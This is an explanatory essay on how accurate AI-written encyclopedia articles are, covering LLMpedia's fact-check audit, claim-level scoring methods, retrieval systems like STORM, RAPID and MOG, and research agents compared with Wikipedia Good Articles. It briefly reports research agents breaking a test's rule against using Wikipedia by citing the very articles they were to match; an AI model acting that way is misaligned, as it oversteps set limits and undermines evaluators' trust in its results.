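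Naboulsi's experiment partly tested the incentive theory, and the results were mixed. On questions about real but obscure works, the estimated share of answers with an invented citation rose from 5% before instruction training to 57% in the final models. But Naboulsi had predicted that training would raise invention most steeply on these questions, and it didn't. Most of the increase also came in the first stage of training, in which models imitate example answers, rather than in the later stages, which reward preferred answers. Naboulsi concedes that instruction-following alone could explain the results. That explanation would be enough for the pressure argument, which depends only on a model doing what the prompt asks.

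### What an outline prevents

A model given no structure to follow might spend 700 words on Bush's wartime work and never mention his education. In Gao and colleagues' study, section descriptions made GPT-4's articles more complete without making them less accurate, which is some evidence that asking for content doesn't always lead a model to invent it.

Omissions are also easy to overlook. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of how well models extract data from documents, counts a value that is in the source but missing from the output as an omission, and a value given where the source has none as a hallucination. LLMpedia's fact-checking covers only the claims that an article makes, so a single accurate sentence would score higher than a full biography with one mistake, even though most readers would prefer the biography.

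### Loosening the demands

The most direct remedy is to make sections optional. The prompt could say that a heading applies only if the model has something specific to put under it, as LLMpedia's already does for the infobox. Another remedy is to let the model mark a section it can't fill. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test in which models extract data from images, tells them to write "#" in a required text field they can't fill. An encyclopedia could use the same mark and have a program delete any section that contains it. The rule has to suit the type of field, however. When a model can't fill a field that has a fixed list of options, SO-Bench tells it to choose the first one, which deliberately puts a made-up answer into the data.

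How well permission to admit uncertainty works depends on the model. In one prompt, Naboulsi wrote that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. Only 31.9% of the answers then contained any citation, compared with 67.7% for the plain question. But in Usman's study, only GPT-5.5 and Opus reliably used the "insufficient evidence" option. Usman also tested five open models with constrained decoding, which kept the option available at all times, and across about 200 trials none of them chose it for the fields that described people's reactions.

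An instruction may also fail if the format contradicts it. Telling models not to guess at people's feelings cut invention in prose from 39% to 4%, but it made no difference for four of six models when the form required an answer. Compulsory headings might override the persona's line about acknowledging uncertainty in the same way, so changing both would be safer.

Another option is to ask for shorter articles on obscure subjects. LLMpedia lowers the link quota for these subjects but still asks for 716 words. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest a gain of a few percentage points from much shorter articles, perhaps more on subjects where the model knows very little. However, in LLMpedia the model would have to decide which subjects are obscure. A prompt that asked for "up to" 716 words would avoid that decision, if the model then wrote less on subjects it knew little about.

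A system could also check each heading for false assumptions before the model writes the section. But weak checking of assumptions makes models worse at answering ordinary questions, as the title of *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) suggests. An unreliable checker would presumably delete good sections along with bad ones.

When Lee and colleagues asked for documents in LaTeX, a markup language for scientific papers, the quality of the writing fell. Most of the loss disappeared when the model wrote plain text first and converted it afterwards. The same method might improve the writing in Wikitext articles, but it wouldn't supply missing facts.

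### An experiment on headings

None of these studies tested whether headings alone cause a model to invent. Usman changed forms, Naboulsi changed requests for citations, and Zhao and colleagues changed length and topics.

A direct test would have one model write about the same people at the same length from four different prompts. The first would have no outline. The second would ask for the outline's topics in an ordinary sentence, to separate the effect of headings from the effect of asking for content. The third would make the headings compulsory, and the fourth would let the model drop any of them. Some outlines should also include a heading such as "Military service" for people who are known never to have served. The number of articles that describe military service anyway would measure how often a heading leads the model to invent.

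The test would have to be fairly large. Detecting a rise in false claims from 10% to 12% takes about 3,800 claims per version by the usual standards, and more in practice because claims in the same article aren't independent. A thousand articles per version would probably be enough. At LLMpedia's prices, generating all 4,000 articles would cost less than $20, so most of the expense would come from checking the claims.

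## Counting errors in a generated article: supported, refuted and unverifiable claims

Few encyclopedia articles are entirely right or entirely wrong. LLMpedia's article on Vannevar Bush gives the correct dates of birth and death but the wrong birthplace, so rating the whole article as right or wrong wouldn't be very informative. Researchers usually split the text into small claims, look for evidence on each one, and record whether it supports the claim.

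### From an article to a list of verdicts

An atomic claim states one fact and makes sense by itself. "He was born there in 1890" doesn't qualify, because the checker sees the claim without the rest of the article and can't tell who was born or where.

Suppose the evidence is a page on Bush that gives his dates, his birthplace and his father's occupation but has nothing on his mother's. The start of his LLMpedia biography would then get verdicts like these:

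| Claim | What the page has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush was born in 1890. | 1890 | Supported |
| Vannevar Bush was born in Searsport, Maine. | Everett, Massachusetts | Refuted |
| Vannevar Bush's father was a sea captain. | Universalist minister | Refuted |
| Vannevar Bush's mother was a schoolteacher. | Nothing | Unverifiable |

The mother's job was probably made up along with the father's, but nothing on the page contradicts it. Most of the disagreement about LLMpedia's accuracy is over claims like this.

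Saeed and Razniewski automated the whole procedure. GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, reads an article and lists up to ten atomic claims, leaving out opinions. A program then looks for evidence using only the subject's name, since a search for "Vannevar Bush Searsport" might find pages that repeat the mistake. The main source is the subject's Wikipedia page. If there isn't one, the program takes up to three pages from other websites, mostly from a list of 133 that includes Britannica and Reuters. GPT-4.1-nano then compares each claim with the evidence and chooses a verdict.

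### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

The procedure goes back to *FActScore*, in which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had three systems write biographies of 183 people. They chose small claims as the unit because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Freelancers split each biography into facts and checked them against English Wikipedia, for about $4 per biography. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the relevant facts from InstructGPT, 58.3% from ChatGPT, and 71.5% from PerplexityAI, which could search the web.

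FActScore labels each relevant fact as either supported or not supported, so a claim that Wikipedia doesn't mention counts against the model. This is sometimes reasonable. PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the actress Julia Faye's notable films, but her page doesn't mention the film and the film's page doesn't mention her, as one of them probably would if the claim were true. In other cases an omission means very little. The annotators rejected a claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* because his page left it out, although the newspaper's page includes it.

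Min and colleagues also replaced the freelancers with a language model that read retrieved passages. The best versions of this automated check came within two percentage points of the human scores overall but were less reliable on individual claims.

Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE in 2024. It used Google Search instead of Wikipedia alone, so it could check subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

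Both methods tried to check every claim, including claims that could not be verified. Of 30 unsupported PerplexityAI claims that Min and colleagues examined, five were subjective, including a prediction that an actor's achievements would prove heroic. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) changed the first step so that the model extracts only verifiable claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version of the method, defines these as claims about a single event or state, with enough detail about time and place to identify it. Human evaluators found VeriScore's claims more sensible than those of the earlier methods across eight kinds of writing.

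Saeed and Razniewski took their three verdicts from VeriScore. But VeriScore's main score doesn't separate contradicted claims from unconfirmed ones. As *Only Say What You Know* (2026) applies it, the score combines the supported share P with a measure of how much the model managed to say:

P = supported claims ÷ all claims

R = supported claims ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F₁ = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

K is the median number of supported claims that models produce on the same kind of task. If K is 40, an article with ten claims, all supported, has P = 1 and R = 0.25, and scores 0.4. An article with 40 claims, 36 of them supported, scores 0.9. LLMpedia's audit has no such measure.

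Many checkers still use two verdicts. *EAVer* (2026) describes one that skips the search when it is already confident about a group of claims and labels anything the evidence doesn't confirm as unsupported. The checking prompt in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) has three labels, but its "Not Supported" label includes names that only appear to be fabricated. The choice of labeling rule can greatly change the error rate measured for the same text.

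### The four rates

LLMpedia's audit turns the three verdicts into four rates:

precision = supported ÷ (supported + refuted)

true rate = supported ÷ all claims

false rate = refuted ÷ all claims

unverifiable rate = unverifiable ÷ all claims

The shares of supported, refuted and unverifiable claims add up to 100%. Precision leaves out the unverifiable claims, so it can be high even when most claims are unverifiable.

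One of the audited articles is *Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, about a research conference. GPT-5-mini wrote it at hop 4. Of its ten claims, Wikipedia supported four, refuted none and left six unverifiable:

precision = 4 ÷ (4 + 0) = 100%

true rate = 4 ÷ 10 = 40%

false rate = 0 ÷ 10 = 0%

unverifiable rate = 6 ÷ 10 = 60%

In their later paper on the public website, Saeed and Razniewski report that web evidence supported five of the six remaining claims. If support from either source is enough to count a claim as true, the true rate rises from 40% to 90%, and precision stays at 100%.

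The word "precision" can be confusing here because in FActScore and VeriScore it means the share of all checked claims that are supported, which is LLMpedia's true rate. The true rate is therefore the right figure to compare with ChatGPT's 58.3% in FActScore, although the two tests differ in their subjects, claims and judges.

Saeed and Razniewski calculate the rates for each article and then average them. An article with one supported claim, one refuted claim and eight unverifiable ones has a precision of 50%, and it counts as much toward the average as an article with ten claims that were all either supported or refuted. This is why GPT-5-mini's average precision is 97.1%, while dividing its average true rate by the sum of its average true and false rates gives 98.3%.

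### The audit of LLMpedia

Saeed and Razniewski drew 1,000 random subjects from GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia, of which 567 had a Wikipedia page. On those, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% unverifiable. They also sampled subjects by hop:

| Sample | Subjects on Wikipedia | True rate | False rate | Unverifiable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hop 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
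| Hop 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| Hop 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random | 56.7% | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

The hop 1 sample has only ten subjects, or about 100 claims, so its false rate of 2% is about two claims. But the fall in the true rate is much too large to be explained by sampling error. Wikipedia supports little more than half of what GPT-5-mini writes about subjects far from Bush, even when those subjects have a page.

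The three models were compared using the first 120,000 subjects from each. One sample contained subjects that all three had written about, and each model also had a separate sample from its own encyclopedia.

| Model | True rate, shared subjects | True rate, model's own subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek | 85.8% | 77.6% |
| Llama | 79.1% | 64.5% |

The shared subjects tend to be famous, which helps every model. GPT-5-mini's 78.6% is higher than its 68.4% in the main audit because the first 120,000 subjects are closer to Bush than most of the million. Precision fell by at most 1.1 points between the two kinds of sample, so nearly all of the decline came from claims that could be neither supported nor refuted from Wikipedia.

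### Obscure knowledge or plausible invention

Saeed and Razniewski describe the main failure in these articles as "silence, not error". On their reading, the unverifiable rate rises as GPT-5-mini moves away from Bush because public sources hardly cover what it writes about, while its rate of false statements doesn't rise. In the abstract, they write more cautiously that "the evidence cannot tell" whether the unverifiable claims are obscure knowledge or plausible hallucination.

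Some of these claims are certainly true. The conference article gained five supported claims when the checker searched beyond Wikipedia. On Wikipedia, the checker reads only the subject's own page, so it would miss a fact like Arbore's job at *Românul*. The web search can also miss evidence because it excludes sites with a quality score below 60. Most unlisted sites get 35 unless their addresses end in .edu, .gov or .org, so a local newspaper with a .com address would normally be excluded, even if it were the best source on a village in Maine.

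The high precision seems to help the evidence-gap reading too. About 97% of the settled claims are right, and if the unverifiable ones were equally accurate, about 98% of all claims would be true:

68.4% + (30.5% × 0.971) ≈ 98%

The settled claims, meaning those found to be supported or refuted, aren't a random sample of all the claims. GPT-5-mini's training text very likely included Wikipedia, so the model may have learned the facts on a subject's page and may do much worse on facts that aren't there. If only half of the unverifiable claims were true, about 84% of all claims would be true, and if none were, 68.4% would be. The audit can't rule out any of these figures.

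A low false rate can also understate the errors in an article, because a claim can be refuted only if a source contradicts it. Biographies usually give one birthplace, so a wrong birthplace is easy to refute. PerplexityAI's claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to various charities is harder to refute. His page doesn't mention any donations, and if the claim is false, no page is likely to say that he gave nothing.

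For the same reason, a short page refutes fewer errors than a long one, so a steady false rate doesn't show steady accuracy when there is less information to check against. Suppose Wikipedia's pages at hop 6 contain a quarter as much information as those at hop 1, and so contradict roughly a quarter as many mistakes. If the model were equally accurate at both hops, the false rate should fall from 2.0% to 0.5%. The actual rate at hop 6 was 1.0%, which on this assumption would mean twice as many mistakes. This is only an illustration, because the quarter is made up and the hop 1 figure rests on two claims.

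Saeed and Razniewski connect the rise in unverifiable claims to the fall in Wikipedia's coverage. The connection can only be indirect, because their Wikipedia rates exclude subjects without a page. At hop 6, 43% of claims about subjects with a page were unverifiable. Either those pages are less detailed, or the model invents more about such subjects, or both.

The comparison between models gives a reason to suspect that some claims were invented. On the shared subjects, all three models were checked against the same Wikipedia pages, yet Llama's true rate was 9.5 points below GPT-5-mini's. A lack of evidence about those subjects would affect both models. Llama's articles could contain more obscure true facts, but it seems more likely that the weaker model made more mistakes.

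Other studies also find that models do worse on obscure subjects. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal et al., 2024) tested 15 models on 7,919 subjects that people had mentioned to chatbots, about half of which had no Wikipedia page. Checked against up to ten Google results per subject, the models consistently did worse on the subjects without Wikipedia pages. In FActScore, the share of ChatGPT's claims that were supported fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. However, both studies count claims that the sources don't mention as failures, so thinner sources could explain part of the difference.

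*PhantomBench* (2026) avoids this problem by asking models about concepts that don't exist. There are no true facts about these concepts for the sources to omit, so any factual description is invented. It reports that models behave much the same way with rare but real concepts. This fits the theory of Kalai and colleagues, who expect errors on facts that appear only once in the training text. *PhantomBench* doesn't measure the share of LLMpedia's unverifiable claims that are false, but its results make a share near zero hard to believe.

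The audit also leaves out the subjects on which invention is most likely. Of the 1,000 random subjects, 433 had no Wikipedia page. The web search found usable evidence for 311 of them, and on those the true rate was 57.6%, with 0.6% of claims refuted and 41.8% unverifiable. The other 122 didn't enter the rates at all. Some may be real places or people that only excluded websites cover. Others may not exist, and an invented subject would normally have no page to use as evidence. If the claims about these 122 counted as unverifiable, the true rate for subjects outside Wikipedia would be:

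(311 × 57.6%) ÷ 433 ≈ 41%

Over all 1,000 subjects, the same calculation gives about 57%. This is the share of claims in a typical article that Saeed and Razniewski's sources confirm, including articles for which they found no source. The share of claims that are true must be higher, but we don't know by how much.

A person with access to archives, local newspapers and specialist books could estimate what share of the unverifiable claims are true. Checking 200 randomly chosen claims, each from a different article, would give an estimate accurate to within about seven percentage points, provided that the person could settle nearly all of them.

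### How far to trust the judge

GPT-4.1-nano must never count missing evidence as refutation. This rule avoids treating gaps in Wikipedia as the model's errors, but it also applies in cases like Julia Faye's, where a fact's absence from both pages is good evidence against it. Min and colleagues put seven of their 30 unsupported claims in that category, compared with 13 that a sentence on Wikipedia directly contradicted. Under LLMpedia's rule, those seven would most likely be unverifiable.

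The first version of Saeed and Razniewski's paper shows how much the method of checking can affect the results. In that version, 74.7% of GPT-5-mini's claims in the random sample were supported, 9.8% refuted and 15.5% unverifiable. The encyclopedia was smaller then, so different subjects could explain part of the change since. But the results for the single-topic runs changed in the same way. For Llama's articles on Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia, the false rate fell from about 18% to under 3% between versions, while the unverifiable rate rose from about 13% to 35%. The articles' average length hardly changed, and the judge was still GPT-4.1-nano. Most likely, the judge now labels many claims unverifiable that it used to label refuted. The 1.2% therefore partly depends on the rules for judging, and it would have been harder to conclude "silence, not error" from the first set of results.

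To test the judge, Saeed and Razniewski had a human annotator review 99 of its verdicts based on Wikipedia and 30 based on web evidence, each set split equally among supported, refuted and unverifiable claims. The annotator agreed with roughly nine in ten of the supported and unverifiable verdicts, but with 81.8% of the refuted verdicts based on Wikipedia and 70.0% of those based on web evidence.

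The Wikipedia figures are inconsistent. An agreement rate of 81.8% means the annotator agreed on 27 of the 33 refuted claims, but the paper also reports that the annotator marked only 24 of the 99 claims as refuted.

Errors among the refuted verdicts barely affect the results, because only 1.2% of claims get that verdict. False claims that the judge marks as supported matter much more, and most of ChatGPT's mistakes were of this kind when Min and colleagues used it as a judge. The human check of LLMpedia included only 33 supported verdicts based on Wikipedia. Even if the annotator had found no contradicted claims among them, the true share could be as high as 9% at 95% confidence, which would add about six percentage points to the false rate.

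Saeed and Razniewski point out that the annotator's corrections largely cancel out, with 37 supported claims in the Wikipedia sample instead of the judge's 33. The corrections might not cancel out in the actual articles, because the sample has equal numbers of each verdict, while supported claims in the articles outnumber refuted ones by more than 50 to 1.

The limit of ten claims matters most for individual articles. The public audit covers 20,092 claims from 2,010 articles, so nearly every article reached the limit. ChatGPT's biographies in FActScore had about 35 facts in 155 words, and at that density an average GPT-5-mini article of 885 words would have about 200. LLMpedia's claims may be larger than FActScore's, but ten is still a small part of the page. If 5% of an article's claims are wrong, ten random ones will include no errors about 60% of the time:

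0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A perfect score for one page is therefore weak evidence that the whole page is accurate. The average over hundreds of pages is more reliable, as long as the ten claims checked on each page are typical of the rest. They may not be, since the judge chooses them and could select too many prominent facts from the opening. Min and colleagues found that facts later in a biography were less accurate for all three systems they tested. If LLMpedia's articles follow the same pattern, selecting too many claims from the opening would overstate their accuracy.

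### The comparison with MMLU

MMLU is a widely used test with thousands of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. The best models score above 90% on it. Saeed and Razniewski emphasize that GPT-5-mini's true rate of 68.4% is more than 21 points below MMLU scores. They take this as evidence that tests with preselected questions miss much of what models know poorly.

Tests with preselected questions, such as MMLU, can miss errors that a model makes when writing articles. MMLU is unlikely to include a question on Northport, Maine, so a model could do well on the test and still invent much of the history of small towns. MMLU also can't measure how accuracy changes over a long text.

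But the 21-point gap doesn't measure a difference in accuracy, because a correct claim in LLMpedia gets no credit if the subject's Wikipedia page doesn't mention it, while every MMLU question has an answer key. Leaving out the unverifiable claims raises GPT-5-mini's score to 97.1%, above the 90% figure for MMLU, but that comparison would unfairly favor LLMpedia because it drops the hardest claims.

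MMLU is also multiple choice, with four options per question, so a model that knows 87% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 90%. A model writing an encyclopedia article has no options to choose from, but it can leave out facts it doesn't know.

A fairer test would ask GPT-5-mini short questions about facts from reliable sources on a random sample of LLMpedia's subjects, and check whether its articles on those subjects get the same facts right. Because both scores would be based on the same facts, any difference between them would come from the form of the task. The gap between the short-question score and MMLU would show how much the choice of subjects matters.

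## Articles written from retrieved sources, and the errors that remain

LLMpedia's fact-checker searches for evidence after GPT-5-mini has written the article. A retrieval-grounded system searches before writing, so it can cover events that happened after its training ended. It can also attach a source to each sentence so readers can check it. Errors can still occur if the search misses the right pages, the model misreports them, or the pages themselves are wrong.

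### STORM: asking questions before writing

A model that has to think of questions about a topic usually comes up with basic ones about what happened, when and where, according to Shao and colleagues. Their STORM system tries to get better questions by having the model play several kinds of editor, each of whom can ask follow-ups. It works in five steps:

1. The model names some related topics, and a program fetches the tables of contents of their Wikipedia articles.
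2. Using these, the model describes up to five editors with different interests. For the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics, one might be an event planner who asks about transport and the budget. A sixth editor covers the basic facts.
3. Each editor questions an "expert", also played by the model, for up to five rounds. The expert turns every question into search queries, and a filter based on Wikipedia's rules on reliable sources removes the worst results. The expert answers from the rest.
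4. The model drafts an outline from memory and then revises it using the conversations.
5. For each section, a program picks the collected pages closest in meaning to the headings, and the model writes the section with citations. Finally, the model removes repetition and writes the lead.

In the 2024 tests, Shao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to generate the questions and GPT-4 to write the articles, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform. The team compared the results with 100 Wikipedia articles that were too recent for the models to have learned, and excluded those articles from the search.

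| Method | ROUGE-1 (shared words) | Share of the human article's names that also appear |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only, with an outline | 25.6 | 5.1% |
| Search on the topic | 28.5 | 7.6% |
| Search on the topic and each heading | 44.3 | 12.6% |
| STORM | 45.8 | 14.1% |
| STORM without an outline | 26.8 | 7.4% |

As the last row shows, STORM without an outline did little better than a model writing from memory. Much of the gain from using an outline may come from extra sources and length, because the program then finds sources for each section and the model writes the sections separately instead of writing the whole article in one go. The automated score for organization was slightly higher without the outline, at 4.87 out of 5 instead of 4.82.

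The conversations helped STORM find more sources. It collected about 100 different sources per article, compared with 40 when the model had to write all its questions in advance.

Ten experienced Wikipedia editors then compared STORM's articles on 20 topics with those from the method in the third row, with two editors judging each topic. They preferred STORM in 26 of the 40 comparisons. On a scale of 1 to 7, they gave STORM 4.00 for organization and the other method 3.25, the only statistically significant difference. For verifiability, they gave STORM 3.80 and the other method 3.85, so they didn't find STORM's articles easier to verify despite the extra research.

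The editors' most common complaint was about tone. One counted 17 uses of "significant" in the article on Lahaina, Hawaii. Shao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the sources, since many web pages have a promotional tone, which the model copied. Nearly as many comments were about unrelated material, such as a long digression on the band KISS in an article about an Australian football final. Still, all ten editors agreed that STORM could help them with research and planning before they write.

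The paper includes a full STORM article on Taylor Hawkins, the drummer of the Foo Fighters. The article cites a source for his birth in Fort Walton, Texas, but he was born in Fort Worth. The same section mentions a younger sister named Heather and, two paragraphs later, an older sister named Heather, citing a different source each time. So a system with a search engine can also get a birthplace wrong, as GPT-5-mini did with Vannevar Bush. A reader can open the source for Fort Walton and find out whether the error came from the page or the model, but can't do this for Searsport, the birthplace GPT-5-mini gave for Bush.

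### RAPID and hierarchical memory organization

STORM's model chooses its editors before it has read anything about the subject, so it can misunderstand the subject from the start. When the topic was *Vultures 1*, an album, STORM researched the birds. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) report this case in *RAPID* and describe a system intended to prevent such errors.

RAPID first searches for the topic and has the model write a short description from the results. A program uses the description to find similar subjects in a collection of about 2.6 million Wikipedia outlines, and the outlines of those subjects serve as examples for the first draft of the new one. The model then breaks the draft into "attributes", single concepts that the article should cover, and turns them into search queries. Given the titles of the pages that come back, it can add or delete sections. The cycle repeats until the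 outline stops changing or the search reaches its limit.

The model also plans the order of writing. For each section, it lists the others that must be written first, and a program sorts the sections accordingly. In an article on a new material, for example, the section on applications might depend on the one on composition. GPT-4o's plans averaged 8.4 sections and 11.9 dependencies. The longest chain of dependencies averaged only 3.6, so the model could write many sections at the same time.

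Gu and colleagues checked the articles with FActScore. These are the results with GPT-4o:

| System | Claims per article | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Search on the topic only | 129 | 56.8% |
| STORM | 398 | 45.6% |
| RAPID without the writing plan | 365 | 45.0% |
| RAPID | 448 | 48.8% |

FActScore counts claims that its reference source doesn't mention as unsupported, so these figures don't mean that half the claims are false. The plan seems to have helped a little, but the simplest system had the highest share of supported claims, probably because it wrote so much less. RAPID's articles had about three times as many supported claims as that system's and four times as many unsupported ones, so whether they are better depends on how much the errors matter to the reader.

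In a separate test, volunteers preferred RAPID's article to STORM's in 27 of 40 comparisons. They rated it higher for relevance and organization but slightly lower for interest.

RAPID still drafts its outline before collecting most of its evidence. *Hierarchical Memory Organization for Wikipedia Generation* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an outline that includes "Controversies" when the search has found nothing about any controversy. The model may then invent something to fill the section, as with LLMpedia's compulsory headings.

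The MOG system reverses the order. It first extracts small, self-contained facts from web pages, summarizes them, and uses the summary to choose subtopics for further searches. A program then groups facts with similar meanings. The model summarizes each group and writes headings based on the summaries, and each fact goes under the heading closest to it in meaning. Large sections go through the same process again to produce subsections. The model then writes each section from its list of sourced facts. Finally, it matches each sentence to the facts that support it, which become the citations.

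Yu and colleagues tested MOG on 100 well-covered subjects from STORM's collection and on 100 subjects with Wikipedia articles that editors had marked as needing expansion. GPT-4o mini judged how well the citations supported the sentences, and the table shows the results.

| System | Well-covered subjects | Subjects needing expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Search on the topic and each heading | 82.3% | 72.7% |
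| STORM | 77.5% | 67.7% |
| MOG | 85.1% | 82.1% |

MOG's advantage is largest on thinly covered subjects, where an outline made in advance should do the most harm. The comparison with STORM isn't quite fair, because STORM used a different search engine and added its citations while writing. The system in the first row is a better comparison, since it used the same search engine as MOG and also added citations afterwards. However, MOG searched more subtopics, so the gain of 9.4 points on thinly covered subjects may not come entirely from how it builds outlines.

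MOG's articles on those subjects averaged 2,049 words, compared with 249 for the human-written ones. Most of MOG's text therefore had no counterpart in the Wikipedia articles, and its reliability depends on the web pages MOG used.

### Research agents against Wikipedia's Good Articles

By 2025 several companies were selling research agents, models that plan their own searches, read the results, and write a long report with citations. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Wiki Live Challenge*, compared such agents' reports with Wikipedia's Good Articles, which have passed a review by an editor for accuracy, neutrality, coverage and writing. They chose 100 of the 304 Good Articles that people had started between March and December 2025. The agents had to write about the same subjects without reading Wikipedia.

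The test has three main scores. For the writing score, Gemini 2.5 Pro compares each agent's article with the human one on 39 criteria from Wikipedia's guidelines and picks a winner for each. The score is the percentage that the agent wins. For coverage, a smaller Gemini model lists the facts in the Wikipedia article and checks whether statements in the agent's article agree with each one:

coverage = facts that the agent's article also states ÷ all facts in the Wikipedia article

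For citation support, a program opens the page cited for each statement, and the model decides whether the page backs it up:

citation support = statements that the cited page backs up ÷ all statements paired with a citation

| Agent | Writing | Coverage | Citation support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 58.3% | 28.8% | 67.0% |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 53.6% | 21.0% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 35.2% | 30.8% | 41.7% |
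| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 31.1% | 25.1% | 57.4% |
| Grok Deep Search | 28.4% | 20.7% | 60.6% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 27.4% | 29.2% | 28.3% |

The best agent beat the human article on most of the writing criteria but contained less than a third of its facts. In the article on parasitic ants, the agents generally did well on broad definitions, while every one of them missed exact figures such as gene counts. (The judge and the winner are both Gemini models, which may have helped the winner. In a sample of 390 decisions, though, the judge agreed with human annotators 84% of the time.)

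Low coverage and low citation support don't necessarily mean that an article is inaccurate. An agent may have picked other facts that are equally true. Some of the cited pages were behind paywalls, and Perplexity probably scored badly on citation support because it cites only some of the pages it reads. Wang and colleagues therefore also counted direct contradictions. Between 3% and 7% of the statements contradicted the agent's own source, and between 7.6% and 24.7% contradicted Wikipedia. LangChain with the older GPT-4.1 contradicted Wikipedia most often, even though it contradicted its own sources least often. Apparently, an agent can follow its sources closely and still be wrong because it chose bad ones.

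The agents also broke the rule against using Wikipedia. A third of Perplexity's statements and nearly a quarter of Gemini 3 Pro's cited the article they were supposed to match. Wang and colleagues removed these statements before measuring coverage.

The agents' articles were all collected in December 2025, and much stronger models have come out since, so some of the gap has probably closed. The agents also tended to do better on subjects whose Wikipedia pages get more views, presumably because popular subjects have more material online. This pattern may last longer, because search doesn't remove models' difficulty with obscure subjects when the web also has less about them.

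### Real sources, wrong sentences

A citation can point to a real and relevant page that doesn't support the sentence. A small model classified about 15% of STORM's sentences as having this problem. Shao and colleagues examined the unsupported sentences in ten articles by hand and found that, most often, STORM had connected facts that its sources didn't connect. Outright invention was less common. In the Lahaina article, STORM wrote that religion had always been the most important part of life in the town, citing a page about Hawaii that never mentions Lahaina.

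Other sentences misreported a source. STORM wrote that workers completed the Crimean Bridge in June 2020, but its source says only that the bridge opened to freight trains that month, six months after the first scheduled passenger train. A few citations were irrelevant. The article on LK-99, a supposed superconductor, compared it to the video game *Battlefield 2042* and cited a guide to the game's graphics settings.

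A sentence may join two true, sourced claims with a "because" that no source supports. Errors like this are hard to catch by checking claims one at a time.

The model may also combine people who share a name, because a search for a common name returns pages about different people. Saeed and Razniewski found a Grokipedia article that blends three men named Martin Schmidt, and another that merges a politician with a basketball player. Every fact in such an article could have a good source and still be about the wrong person. In LLMpedia, if two subjects have exactly the same name, such as the German city of Dresden and an American town, the program treats the second as a repeat of the first and creates no article on it.

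### Grokipedia and LLMpedia on the same subjects

Text can also lose some of a good source's accuracy while staying close to it. Saeed and Razniewski call this the "retrieval trap", because the resemblance makes the text look more reliable than it is. They tested it on 1,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia subjects that also had Grokipedia articles. GPT-5-mini wrote new LLMpedia articles on these subjects from memory, and the usual judge checked up to ten claims from each article.

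| | LLMpedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| True rate, checked against Wikipedia | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| Refuted | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Unverifiable | 13.3% | 19.1% |
| True rate, checked against other websites | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia's wording | 0.256 | 0.493 |
| Average length in words | 2,016 | 7,376 |

The similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and compares the words in two texts, giving more weight to distinctive ones. An earlier 2025 study by Taha Yasseri and Saeedeh Mohammadi, which Saeed and Razniewski cite, found scores of 0.46 to 0.49 between Grokipedia and Wikipedia, so the two measurements roughly agree. Grokipedia's similarity to Wikipedia is about twice LLMpedia's, but Wikipedia supports fewer of Grokipedia's claims than of LLMpedia's.

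Saeed and Razniewski ran this comparison on their own system, and the difference in article length makes the result hard to interpret. Grokipedia's articles are more than three times as long, so they can include details that Wikipedia leaves out, which would raise the unverifiable rate even if every detail were true. When the judge used other websites instead, LLMpedia's lead shrank from 6.9 points to 2.9, which is barely more than chance could produce in a sample of this size.

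The difference in refuted rates is harder to dismiss. Grokipedia's rate was more than twice LLMpedia's against both kinds of evidence, and with about 10,000 claims from each encyclopedia, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Merged biographies could explain some of it. Grokipedia's articles are also longer. If the rates hold throughout the articles and both encyclopedias have the same density of facts, an average Grokipedia article has about eight times as many false claims as an LLMpedia one, but also more than three times as many supported ones.

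The result shows that resemblance to Wikipedia is a bad measure of accuracy, which is a problem for the many studies, including STORM's, that use word overlap with Wikipedia as one of their scores. It doesn't show that writing from memory is generally more accurate than writing from sources. The subjects were among the most famous on Wikipedia, where memory works best, and Grokipedia's lower scores could also come from a weaker model or a poor search.

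### Invented citations and Wikipedia's ban

Retrieval mostly prevents invented references if the program accepts only citations to pages that the search returned. But people who paste a chatbot's answer into Wikipedia may not have used such a program, so a volunteer has to check every reference.

A real reference may not support the article that cites it. In 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*, Ilyas Lebleu of the volunteer group WikiProject AI Cleanup described an article on an obscure beetle that cited a real paper in a French journal. The paper was about a crab and never mentioned the beetle. Checking that the reference existed would not have caught the error, and most English-speaking readers couldn't have checked what the paper said. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, has spot-checked their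 citations since ChatGPT's release to make sure the sources are real.

Wikipedia's rules have become stricter in stages. In August 2025, the English edition began letting editors nominate suspected AI-written articles for speedy deletion. Under a guideline of November 24, 2025, which Willison (2025) quotes, people weren't supposed to use language models to write new articles from scratch. The guideline didn't cover additions to existing articles, and many editors saw it as a placeholder, as Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. More than 40 editors discussed a replacement and overwhelmingly supported it.

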